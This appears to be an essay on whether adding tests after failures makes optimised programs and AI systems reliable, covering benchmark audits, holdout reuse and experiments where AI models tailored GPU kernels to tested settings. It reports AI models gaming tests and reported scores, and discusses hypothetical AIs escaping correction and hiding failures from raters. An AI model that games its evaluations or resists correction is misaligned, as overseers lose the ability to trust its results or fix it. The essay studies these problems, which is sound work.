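Some tools that construct programs automatically add tests after each round, using a verifier that can prove that no counterexample exists. Most loops of this kind have no such verifier and stop when someone has looked for failures and found none.

Suppose the finder catches a faulty winner 99% of the time. A loop that needs nine counterexamples then reaches the correct program 91% of the time, but one that needs 1,000 does so only about once in 23,000 attempts. On average, the longer loop stops after about 100 rounds, with a faulty program that has passed about 100 tests.

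A 99% success rate may be optimistic. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) measured how well language models write tests that expose faulty solutions to programming problems. The model with the highest overall score, Qwen3-32B, scored 52.2 out of 100 on programs that gave wrong answers and 21.2 on programs that ran too slowly. Human experts did substantially better. Newer models would probably do better too, but faults that are hard to find will still be the last to remain as tests are added each round.

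### The case against patching

So far, the loop has searched the same set of candidates in every round. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy* considers a harder case, where the set keeps growing. In his story, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. When it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then moves on to cocaine, inventing a drug that isn't on their list, paying humans to administer heroin, and finally an advertising campaign for heroin. Each penalty works for a while. Eventually the AI is so capable that the programmers can no longer change it against its will, and it finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates.

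Neither limit on the number of rounds applies here, because both assume a fixed set of candidates. Good behaviour after a patch is also weak evidence, because the next bad option may not be available yet.

Yudkowsky doubts that giving the AI examples of what people don't want would solve this. The single word "poisonous" describes an extremely complicated set of molecules, and a list of examples is likely to leave out some of what matters. He concedes that the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and letting the programmers correct it, but he would not want to rely on that.

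In a comment on the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that maximising a goal with ad hoc penalties looks doomed. He concludes that sensible people won't build AI that way, and that the argument counts against this design more than against AI in general. This limits how far the argument supports premise 3. It applies most strongly to an optimiser that pursues an explicit but wrong goal as hard as it can, and less strongly to a training process in which one correction changes behaviour in many situations.

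In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) accepts that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works well in most fields. He thinks humanity probably survives if this also works for AI alignment, so he looks at how it might not work, concentrating on the step where somebody has to notice the failure.

Optimising a system can hide its problems. Wentworth gives the example of an executive who pays software developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They stop the software from reporting errors, and customers have the same trouble as before. He thinks the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's outputs and training favours what they rate highly. This removes the mistakes that raters notice and selects for those they overlook.

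A finder that always misses the same 1% of faults is worse than one that misses 1% at random. If a search can produce 10,000 faulty candidates that score well and the finder would overlook 100 of them, repeatedly adding tests and searching again removes the other 9,900. Only the 100 that the finder can't detect are left, and the search may return one of them. Wentworth believes that feedback from raters makes an AI's remaining problems much harder to see, but his essay offers analogies rather than measurements of real systems.

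He also describes cases where nobody knows what to look for. In one, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and shares the plans without asking whether the design is easy to turn into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but its harm appeared only after decades of large-scale use, so a laboratory test could not have revealed it.

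Some goals don't allow trial and error at all. Wentworth borrows Christiano's example of a voter named Bob. A campaigner can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but can't run a similar experiment to find out whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

### The case for fixing failures as they appear

Software teams have used a version of the loop for decades. After fixing a bug, they keep a test for it and rerun the whole suite whenever the program changes. Some tests in the suite are *regression tests*, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes as tests that pass both before and after a fix, to ensure that the fix has not broken anything else. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database program, do not count a reported bug as fixed until their suite contains a test that would expose it,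 and they have added thousands of tests this way.

Fred Brooks estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that repairing a defect has a 20 to 50% chance of introducing another. If each repair adds r new faults on average, removing one original fault and all the faults that follow from it takes an average of 1/(1 − r) repairs. That is 1.25 repairs at Brooks's lower figure and 2 at the higher one, so the process ends. With the thousand faulty programs, each "repair" replaces one fault with exactly one other, so r = 1, and the loop ends only because it runs out of inputs.

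A programmer who sees a failing test usually looks for the cause and may fix a group of failures at once. An automatic search may receive only a pass or fail result for each candidate. The long record of regression testing is therefore good evidence that adding tests helps when people make the repairs, but weaker evidence that it helps when an optimiser does.

AI developers make a similar argument about whole systems. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare is to treat today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this iterative deployment, though it adds that lessons from earlier models are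 "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited use by employees, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that could interrupt its work. The company reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. If so, the model learned something from each incident about situations that were not in the tests, which should not be expected if premise 3 is true.

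The evidence is limited, however. OpenAI gives no failure rates, and it made several changes at once. When it replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, but those same situations had prompted the safeguards. OpenAI also does not claim that a growing suite is enough. It writes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and wants close monitoring and the ability to pause alongside the tests.

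Quintin Pope (2023) offers a more theoretical defence in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, arguing that people who worry about AI borrow too much from computer security. A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. He thinks training is different because nobody is looking for holes in the training method. If a method produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time, using it once does not make it less effective the next time.

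Pope also objects to reasoning from the huge number of possible minds, because training reaches only a small part of the space of possible minds. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters, in a network that has nearly 30 million.

The thousand faulty programs are a problem for the first argument. They involve no adversary, yet every round produces another fault, because the score rewards faults. Pope's argument is more convincing when the score doesn't reward the fault, and elsewhere in the essay he advises against rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this can be hard, because developers often use a learned reward whose details they don't know.

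### Where the two sides part

OpenAI agrees that no fixed suite can anticipate everything, and Wentworth agrees that fixing problems as they appear usually works. They disagree about whether the next system will be similar enough to the current one for people to anticipate its failures from those they have already seen. OpenAI bases its case on continuous progress. Yudkowsky's story depends on new options appearing between rounds, and on a final round after which nobody can make corrections.

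Gradual progress seems necessary for the defenders' case but not sufficient. Leaded petrol spread gradually, yet its damage went unrecognised for a long time. The failures also have to be visible, and mild enough that people can try again. An ordinary sorting program meets these conditions fairly well, so the defenders' argument is the stronger one there, at least for wrong answers that somebody checks. Past success with simpler systems is much weaker evidence about an AI that could hide its failures or resist correction.

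*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether people could start with a moderately powerful AI that accepts correction in situations similar to its training, and carefully work towards one that accepts correction in every situation. Its author takes the idea seriously, but thinks that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and would probably fail.

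### What happened when researchers expanded test suites for code

Researchers who measure how well language models write code have often found that their test suites were too weak. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced one of the first large corrections, EvalPlus, which used a language model and automatic changes to existing inputs to generate new tests for HumanEval, a popular set of short programming tasks. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), the new suite was 81 times as large as the original, and the models' measured success fell by 13.6 to 15.3% on average.

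Most of the new tests were redundant. A reduced version, 47 times smaller than the expanded suite, was about as effective. That works out to less than twice as many tests as the original HumanEval. A suite can therefore become much larger without rejecting many more wrong programs.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why random tests miss certain faults. The task is to add up the distances from every point in a tree-shaped network to its root. A simple program traces each path separately, which is fast enough on most random trees because their paths are short. It becomes far too slow when the tree is one long chain, which a random generator will almost never produce.

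To find such cases, He and colleagues asked a language model to describe several flawed solutions to each problem, think of situations in which they would fail, and write programs to generate those situations. They added simpler tests and took the expected answers from correct human-written programs. The collection, HardTests, covers 26,600 problems. They compared it with two older collections, TACO and CodeContests, on a sample of these problems, using the verdicts of the programming competitions' own tests as the truth. The table gives each suite's *precision*, the percentage of programs passing it that are correct.

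| Programs tested | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a small model (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B), hardest problems | 17.8 | 10.8 | 55.9 |
| By the same model, average over difficulty levels | 61.0 | 51.6 | 79.2 |
| By GPT-4o, average over difficulty levels | 87.8 | 84.7 | 93.2 |
| By people, average over difficulty levels | 81.5 | 77.9 | 79.1 |

On the hardest problems, the new tests had more than three times the precision of TACO's tests for the small model's programs, but 44% of the programs that passed were still wrong. For human-written programs, the new tests were slightly less precise than TACO's, although they wrongly rejected far fewer correct programs. He and colleagues think the difference comes from slow programs, which the new tests are good at catching. Slowness accounted for 30.0% of the models' incorrect programs and 14.9% of the human ones. A suite that works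 well on one optimiser's output may therefore work less well on another's.

Precision depended heavily on the kind of test. For the small model on the hardest problems, it was 8.0% with only the tests that a language model wrote directly. Adding tests from generator programs raised it to 47.7%, and adding the tests aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 55.9%.

He and colleagues then trained the model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, rewarding it only when a program passed every test. They did this separately with TACO's tests and with their own, then measured the results on 105 other problems. The model solved 38.5% of these on a single attempt before training, 37.0% after training on TACO's tests and 39.4% after training on the new tests. With ten attempts per problem, the share solved rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with the new tests.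 The single-attempt differences amount to one or two problems and may be noise. The ten-attempt result is better evidence that stronger tests lead the optimiser to better candidates.

*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later used a loop to improve the tests themselves. The researchers had a language model write a test generator for each problem, then ran the tests on large pools of solutions already known to be right or wrong. Whenever a wrong solution passed or a right one failed, they gave the case back to the model, which looked for the cause and revised the generator. The final suites accepted 89.37% of correct solutions and rejected 90.89% of incorrect ones. They averaged 40 tests per problem, compared with 96 in the original CodeContests.

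This is real progress from failure-driven testing, and it needed fewer tests. But the solutions stayed the same while the tests improved, whereas an optimiser would change its solutions in response to the new tests. A suite that lets through 9% of incorrect programs may be good enough to grade one attempt, but a search that tries many incorrect programs will probably find one that passes.

### What wrong tests cost

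The suites that Cai and colleagues built also rejected more than 10% of correct solutions. In a test-and-fix loop, a wrong test can remove every correct candidate, and adding more tests will not bring them back. The search then continues and returns a program that passes the wrong test. If each added test has an independent 1% chance of rejecting a correct program, that program has only a 37% chance of passing 100 of them.

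Two audits by OpenAI suggest that wrong tests are common even in suites that experts have checked. Each task in SWE-bench, one of the two collections behind *ImpossibleBench*, comes with tests that should pass only after the problem is fixed, and regression tests for everything else. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a new review of 138 of those 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of cases. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description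 had left out. OpenAI picked tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole collection, but it still amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels SWE-bench Verified as flawed.

Faulty tests can even favour the wrong candidates. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. A competent programmer without that knowledge would probably have failed, so the tests measured familiarity with one solution rather than the ability to write a correct one.

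OpenAI then recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' success rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human check classified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate team of engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions, while others covered so little that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers considered weak coverage the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

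OpenAI attributes many of the overly strict tests to how programmers write them. Programmers add a test to confirm one specific change, and the test may depend on details that another correct solution would not share. Engineers in the test-and-fix loop can easily make the same mistake, because they write each test right after seeing a particular failure, often with a particular repair in mind. The sorting company can avoid this by checking only the order and contents of the output, which any correct method gets right.

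## Whether hidden tests stay valid under repeated optimisation

An obvious reply to the argument is to hide some tests from the optimiser. Suppose the sorting company sets aside 3,000 lists, drawn at random from its customers' data, and tries only the finished program on them. The search could not adapt to these lists, so if the program sorts all 3,000 correctly, this again shows a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, however large the search space was.

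The problem arises when the program fails and the engineers keep changing something, rerunning the search and testing the next winner on the same 3,000 lists until one passes. The hidden lists have then influenced which program the company keeps, even though the optimiser has never seen them. Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse, because what someone tests next depends on earlier results from the same data.

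### How scores reveal hidden answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much competitors can learn about hidden answers from their scores alone. It considers machine-learning competitions like those on the website Kaggle, where the organisers publish the questions, withhold the answers and show each entry's score on a public leaderboard. Suppose there are 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits many sets of random guesses. About half of the entries score above 50% by luck. The competitor discards the others and builds a final entry that answers each question the way most of the lucky entries did.

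A lucky entry is on average only about 0.6 percentage points better than chance, but the majority vote combines hundreds of these small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, the final entry should score about 61% on the leaderboard, but it will still be right only half the time on any other questions. The false gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this doesn't prevent the false gain because the lucky differences are much larger than the rounding.

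An honest analyst can do the same thing by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 20,000 records, half for training and half held out. Each record had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no method could predict the labels of new records better than a coin toss. As a seemingly sensible precaution, the analyst kept only measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half, which was no longer an independent check because the analyst had used it to choose the measurements.

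### Limiting what each test reveals

The simplest remedy is to use new hidden tests every time. The sorting company can do this easily if it has a random generator and a trusted program to supply the answers. Where tests are hard to produce, making a fresh set for every question soon becomes impractical. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by Dwork's group, gave an efficient method for which the amount of hidden data required grows only with the square root of the number of questions. This is close to the best that any efficient method can do if it must answer every question accurately.

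The *reusable holdout* gets around this limit by giving a new answer only when one is needed. Dwork and colleagues place a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. It works as follows:

1. The analyst asks how well a candidate does on average.
2. Thresholdout calculates the candidate's average on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 with a little random noise added, it returns the training average. The analyst could have calculated that anyway.
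4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus some noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

An answer in step 3 reveals only that the two averages are close. The number of questions the analyst can ask therefore grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided few candidates overfit. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When the researchers made 20 of the 10,000 measurements informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

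However, the proven guarantee requires about 17 million held-out records to answer 1,000 questions to within 0.1 at 95% confidence with a budget of ten. The simulation had 10,000 records and used settings too weak for the proof, so at that scale only the experiment supports the method.

Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for leaderboards. It stores a competitor's best score and reveals a new one only if it is better by a set margin; otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score can improve at most about 100 times, so most submissions give the competitor very little information. The largest possible error grows roughly with the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises that limit by about 26%, whereas the false gain on an ordinary leaderboard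 can grow about 32-fold, unless the score reaches its maximum first.

The Ladder ranked 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition in almost the same order as Kaggle did. This suggests that the method puts honest competitors at little disadvantage, but it is weaker evidence that the method prevents overfitting, because that competition had seen little of it.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a flaw in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the hidden set is small.

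Both methods also fit badly with the test-and-fix loop. They work by telling the engineers as little as possible, but engineers usually want to see the input that caused a fault so they can fix it, and a hidden list is no longer hidden once they add it to the suite. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), which describes AI agents that work on training data for language models, counts held-out results as ordinary feedback if they guide a revision, and requires a fresh held-out test for that revision. *Hard to Fool* (2026), about a language model that searches for trading strategies, allows the held-out data to be used only once.

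### A hidden setting for 22 kernel-writing tasks

Gallego ran his loop, which keeps a revision only if it scores higher, on two sets of GPU kernel tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote the kernels. In most tasks, each kernel ran at three settings, such as three grid sizes. Its score was zero if any output was wrong, and otherwise an average of its speeds as a share of what the hardware could do. After every attempt, the model saw the kernel's speed and correctness at each of these settings. Gallego kept one more setting hidden and tested only the final kernel on it, once, so the hidden result could not influence the search.

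Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the original at the tested settings. At the hidden setting, 16 of these 53 kernels (30%) were less than 5% faster or gave wrong output. Ten of the 16 were slower than the original, four ran at about the same speed, and two gave wrong output.

| Cause | Cases | Example: speed-up when tested | Speed-up at hidden setting |
|---|---|---|---|
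| Branching on or tuning to the tested settings | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code on an untested branch | 2 | 36.5 | wrong output |
| Overfitting to the statistics of the test data | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Harmless | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

The first example is the sumcheck task, a step in some cryptographic proofs that adds up products of d functions. The value of d was 2 at every tested setting and 3 at the hidden one, which also used a different prime number for its arithmetic. In its fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and hand-optimised the calculation there to need only three multiplications. Every other value of d went to a general routine that the model had no reason to make fast.

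The task description required the models not to build the settings into the program as constants. The winning kernel met this requirement, since it read d at run time and then checked whether it was 2. Programmers often write a fast path for a common case, and a user who only needs d = 2 would be happy with this kernel. At d = 3 it still gave correct answers, a little more slowly than the original.

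Another kernel by Opus 4.7 did worse without any such branch, so a search for suspicious branches would have missed the problem. The model rewrote a multiplication routine to use small tables, which made the kernel 2.10 times as fast in the tests. Each thread used the routine three times in the tests but 15 times at the hidden setting, where the tables no longer fitted in the processor's registers and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the original speed.

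The wrong output in the table came from a kernel by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The kernel's code for one kind of arithmetic contained a slightly wrong constant. On the same task, GPT-5.5 wrote the equivalent code with the right constant and kept a 27-fold speed-up at the hidden setting. Both kernels passed every test because the tests never used that kind of arithmetic.

In the example of overfitting to statistics, the kernel sorts items into buckets. The test data spread the items evenly, but at the hidden setting about 38% of them belonged in one bucket, and the kernel had to process those one after another. In the harmless cases, the kernel was already running close to the memory's top speed at the hidden setting, so no kernel could have been much faster.

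### When the instructions named the hidden setting

Three of the task descriptions accidentally revealed the hidden setting. Four winning kernels contained a special branch for that setting and passed, so they count among the 37 wins that carried over. The 30% figure therefore understates how often the models wrote code for particular settings.

Gallego then ran these three tasks again with all three models, once with the original description and once with the hidden setting removed from it. With the original description, four of the nine kernels had a special branch for the hidden setting. All four branches disappeared with the edited description. But GPT-5.5 now wrote one for a hidden width of 32 bytes, which a model can guess without being told because it is standard in a published signature scheme.

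It is less clear that the leak helped kernels to pass, since seven of nine passed with it and eight without it. Gallego points to GPT-5.5's kernel for Kyber, an encryption standard, which was 2.31 times as fast as the original at the hidden setting with the leak and 0.68 times as fast without it. But the other two models did better on Kyber without the leak. Gemini went from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from wrong output to 2.29. Gemini had also reached 3.96 in the first experiment with the same leak that was present when it scored 0.54. When runs under the same conditions differ that much, a single pair of runs can't show whether the leak helped GPT-5.5.

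The main experiment has similar limits. One author ran it on one type of chip, with a single run for each pairing of task and model. Most runs had 10 to 15 rounds, although *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), the earlier paper on the scientific tasks, used 25 for one task. A language model assigned the causes and Gallego reviewed them; a second model agreed with the first in 15 of 21 cases. When Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's runs, sumcheck again fell to 0.89 at the hidden setting, but because of a different specialisation. The improvement in the second run again held at the hidden setting, and the third run produced no improvement.

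Some of the smaller losses may be noise. In *Metal-Sci*, two kernels for the heat equation were no faster than the original when tested, yet they measured 0.86 and 0.82 at the hidden setting. A result of 0.94 on a scientific task is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. Wrong outputs and a fall from 8.14 to 0.90 are much harder to explain as noise. The 30% is a rough figure, but the experiment shows that a model can tailor code to particular tests without being asked to cheat.

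### How far to trust a reused score

Gallego also gives a formula for how much a score can be trusted after a search has used it. Suppose that N tests come at random from the situations of actual use, that scores span a range of B, and that the optimiser receives k bits of feedback over the whole search. A loop that reveals only whether each revision beat the current best gives one bit per round. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's true average score is further below its measured score than

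r = B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

The argument is similar to the one for the single-round sample-size formula, with the number of possible feedback histories replacing the size of the search space. A record of k bits can take at most 2^k forms, and each leads the optimiser along one path, so the search could propose at most 2^(k+1) different candidates, including the starting one. These candidates are fixed before anyone draws the tests, even if nobody could list them, so a similar sum over them gives the formula.

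This is a substantial reply to premise 1, because the formula does not depend on the size of the search space. An optimiser that could produce any program, but learns only ten bits from the tests, can do little to fit them.

Three tests are still far too few. For k = 10, N = 3 and β = 0.05, the sum under the root is (11 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 6 = 1.77, so r is 1.33B. This is larger than the score's whole range, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing r to 0.1B takes about 530 tests, and each further bit of feedback adds about 35 more. Gallego's models saw three speeds per round, each stored as a 64-bit number. Ten rounds therefore gave them 1,920 bits, which would require about 67,000 tests. Most of those bits are probably useless to a model, but the formula counts them all because it covers the worst case.

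Real competitions also reuse hidden tests well beyond the point where the formula gives a useful guarantee. The ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If one team saw just ten of those scores, each a whole number of tasks solved, it would receive about 67 bits of information. Even if the tasks were a random sample, the formula would then guarantee the team's score only to within about 50 percentage points.

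Gallego also describes an attack that comes within a constant factor of the formula, which suggests that the formula is not too pessimistic to matter. The attack assumes that the tests fall into m equally likely kinds, and that a program can recognise each kind and run faster or slower on it by an amount σ. By chance, the N tests will include more of some kinds than others. The optimiser pairs up the kinds and uses one comparison per pair to find out which is more common in the tests. Its final program is fast on the more common kind in each pair and slow on the other.

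In actual use, the gains and losses cancel out, but the test score rises on average by at least (σ/8)√(m/N). With 48 tests (N) of 12 kinds (m) and the largest possible σ, six comparisons add at least 3 points on average on a 100-point scale. In a simulation, they added about 14.

### Settings that nobody can guess

The attack works only if the program can recognise its tests. Kyber and similar schemes use a handful of standard prime numbers, so a model can write a branch for each. But if the grid size is drawn at random from 100,000 possible values, 100 branches for exact sizes would cover only 0.1% of them.

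Gallego proves that if a program names at most L settings, and the most likely setting has probability p, the average false gain with N tests is at most 2σL√(p/N). With 128 named settings, 2,048 tests and 100,000 equally likely sizes, this bound is 0.018σ. A simulated attack on the same scale, but with guessable settings, gained about 0.14σ. Gallego's hidden grid sizes included 192 and 1,536, which exposed two tuned kernels because the models had prepared for powers of two.

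The proof covers only branches that name exact settings. A program can instead group settings, such as all sizes above 1,000. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely settings, an attack that grouped settings gained more than 40 times as much as one that named exact values. The proof also does not cover the sorting program that stops at ten numbers, since that program does not recognise any particular list.

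Gallego also recommends that designers check that the task description does not reveal the hidden setting. He advises them to measure whatever the search is optimising, not just correctness, because eight of the nine kernels tuned to the tested settings gave correct output at the hidden setting but ran more slowly than the original. They should also state the cause of each failure, since a failure rate alone mixes overfitting with harmless cases. A text search for branches on exact settings is an easy first check, but it misses kernels like the one whose tables overflowed the registers.

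None of this helps with a fault that the oracle ignores, such as the sorting program's readable copies of customers' lists.

### Why reused test sets have held up

In practice, people have reused the same test sets for years with less damage than the theory allows. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the findings of two 2019 studies as surprising. Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on a new set of pictures made to match ImageNet, which thousands of papers had already used. The models ranked in a remarkably similar order on both sets. Accuracy fell on the new pictures, but Recht and colleagues thought that slightly harder pictures were a more likely reason than reuse. Roelofs and colleagues looked at Kaggle competitions, which decide the final ranking on a second hidden set. The public ranking was usually a good guide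 to the final one, even when thousands of teams submitted entries.

There are exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data with nearly 2,000 participants. Luboš Motl's team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and finished first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows large gaps between public and final scores in other competitions.

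Blum and Hardt suggest one reason such cases are not more common. If people use the hidden set only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than the last, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Most are also looking for a better method, and when they find one, their entries perform well on new data too. Motl's team optimised the score itself, which is the risk identified in the theory.

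An AI agent may behave more like Motl's team, because it can make hundreds of attempts and act on every digit of every score. The evidence so far is thin. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments by Toledo and colleagues with agents that enter Kaggle-style competitions. The agents normally chose their final entry by its score on the validation data that had guided their search. When the researchers chose by the test score instead, the share of entries that won medals rose by 9 to 13 percentage points.

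That figure does not measure overfitting alone. Picking the entry with the highest test score favours lucky entries, so some of the gain would appear even if the agents had not overfitted. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to reuse of the validation data and partly to agents that gamed the scores they reported. It also mentions programming errors that inflated scores.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) is more optimistic. It considers an agent that repeatedly changes a training script, trains a model and gets feedback from the same validation set. The agent could in principle overfit badly, but the paper uses a compression argument to explain why the gap stays small in ordinary machine-learning research. If a short text can describe everything the agent has learned from the hidden data, the agent cannot have fitted much of it. Dwork and colleagues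 also use compression to prove one of their results. The argument would cover an agent that finds a simple improvement. Gallego's sumcheck kernel is a harder case, because all the tests had d = 2 and a check for that takes only a few characters.

Statistical corrections also depend on the hidden data having stayed hidden. *Hard to Fool* cites an experiment in which Gençay planted a trading strategy that had access to future prices. Its ratio of return to risk was impossibly good, yet it passed two standard checks for overfitting. Those checks adjust for the number of strategies tried, but they can't detect that one of them used future prices.

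## What it means for a failure to be unanticipated

Hiding a test from the optimiser does not help if the test lacks the input or the check that would expose the fault. According to premise 4, some failures cannot appear in the suite because nobody thought of them. The testers may have missed a particular input, kept a condition such as temperature the same in every test, had no check for the harm, or tested the parts of a system only one at a time. The system may also behave differently during a test, or interfere with it. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for the others.

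### An untried tone and an untried temperature

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit occupied 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire. The wiring was set by 1,800 bits, so there were 2^1800 possible circuits. The search loaded each candidate onto the real chip, fed it five bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it higher the more its average output voltage differed between the two tones.

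After 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, the best one produced a steady 5 volts for the higher tone and a steady 0 volts for the lower one. Many people had thought this impossible, because the circuit had no clock to time the tones.

The search had used only two frequencies, so Thompson tried others. The output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, but it flickered in between. A 3 kHz tone is an *untried input of a familiar kind*, which anybody could think of and test in a few seconds. The flickering is a failure only if the finished device will receive such tones. The output was steady over wide ranges around the two original frequencies, which shows that untried inputs often cause no trouble.

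The tests did not vary temperature. During the search, the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31°C. Thompson heated it to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each temperature, the output for one of the two original tones was no longer steady. Testing any number of other tones at the usual temperature would not have revealed this failure.

The circuit also depended on physical details that no wiring diagram shows. Some of the cells it needed had no connection through which they could affect the output. Thompson suggested they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects on their neighbours. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. He did not try a second chip, but he expected trouble with that too, because no two chips are physically identical. *Evolving oscillators in silico*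 (1999) later reported that the frequencies of other evolved circuits depended on temperature and the particular piece of silicon.

Someone could have anticipated this failure, because a circuit without a clock has to get its timing from its components, whose properties change with temperature. Thompson called the result unsurprising. The search produced a circuit that worked only in a narrow range of temperatures because the score did not penalise this.

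The damage was also easy to repair. Another circuit in the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect at the new position, and the search found a perfect one after 100 more generations. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He hoped evolution would then find general circuits more easily than specialised ones, but he was not certain, because nobody can test every combination of conditions.

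### A harm that no oracle scores

Varying the temperature would not expose the sorting program that leaves readable copies of customers' lists, since no oracle checks for them.

Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* puts into symbols how a search can arrive at such a program. Let U be the score and V what the designer really wants. The designer thinks through a set of options, Π_N, and finds that one of them, π₁, has the highest expected score:

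E[U | π₁] ≥ E[U | π] for every π in Π_N

Since π₁ also does well by V, the designer concludes that U is a good score. But the machine searches another set of options, Π_M. This set includes π₁, but also an option π₀ that the designer never considered, with

E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁] and E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁].

The designer may have judged every option in Π_N correctly. The mistake is to assume that the best option in Π_N is also the best in Π_M.

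Yudkowsky's example comes from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI should maximise improvements in how well it compresses its sensory data. Schmidhuber expected this goal to produce science and art, because finding a pattern in data allows a shorter description. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could instead build a device that encrypts a long, regular string of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The encrypted string looks random, so the AI cannot compress it at first. With the key, it can compress a million digits into a short formula. The device can repeat this with new keys, so the AI can keep improving its compression without doing any science.

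Nobody built this AI, so the example shows a gap in an argument but not how often such gaps occur in real searches. GenProg's empty lists are a real case. The researchers presumably had in mind programs that sort a list, but the search also covered programs that return an empty one.

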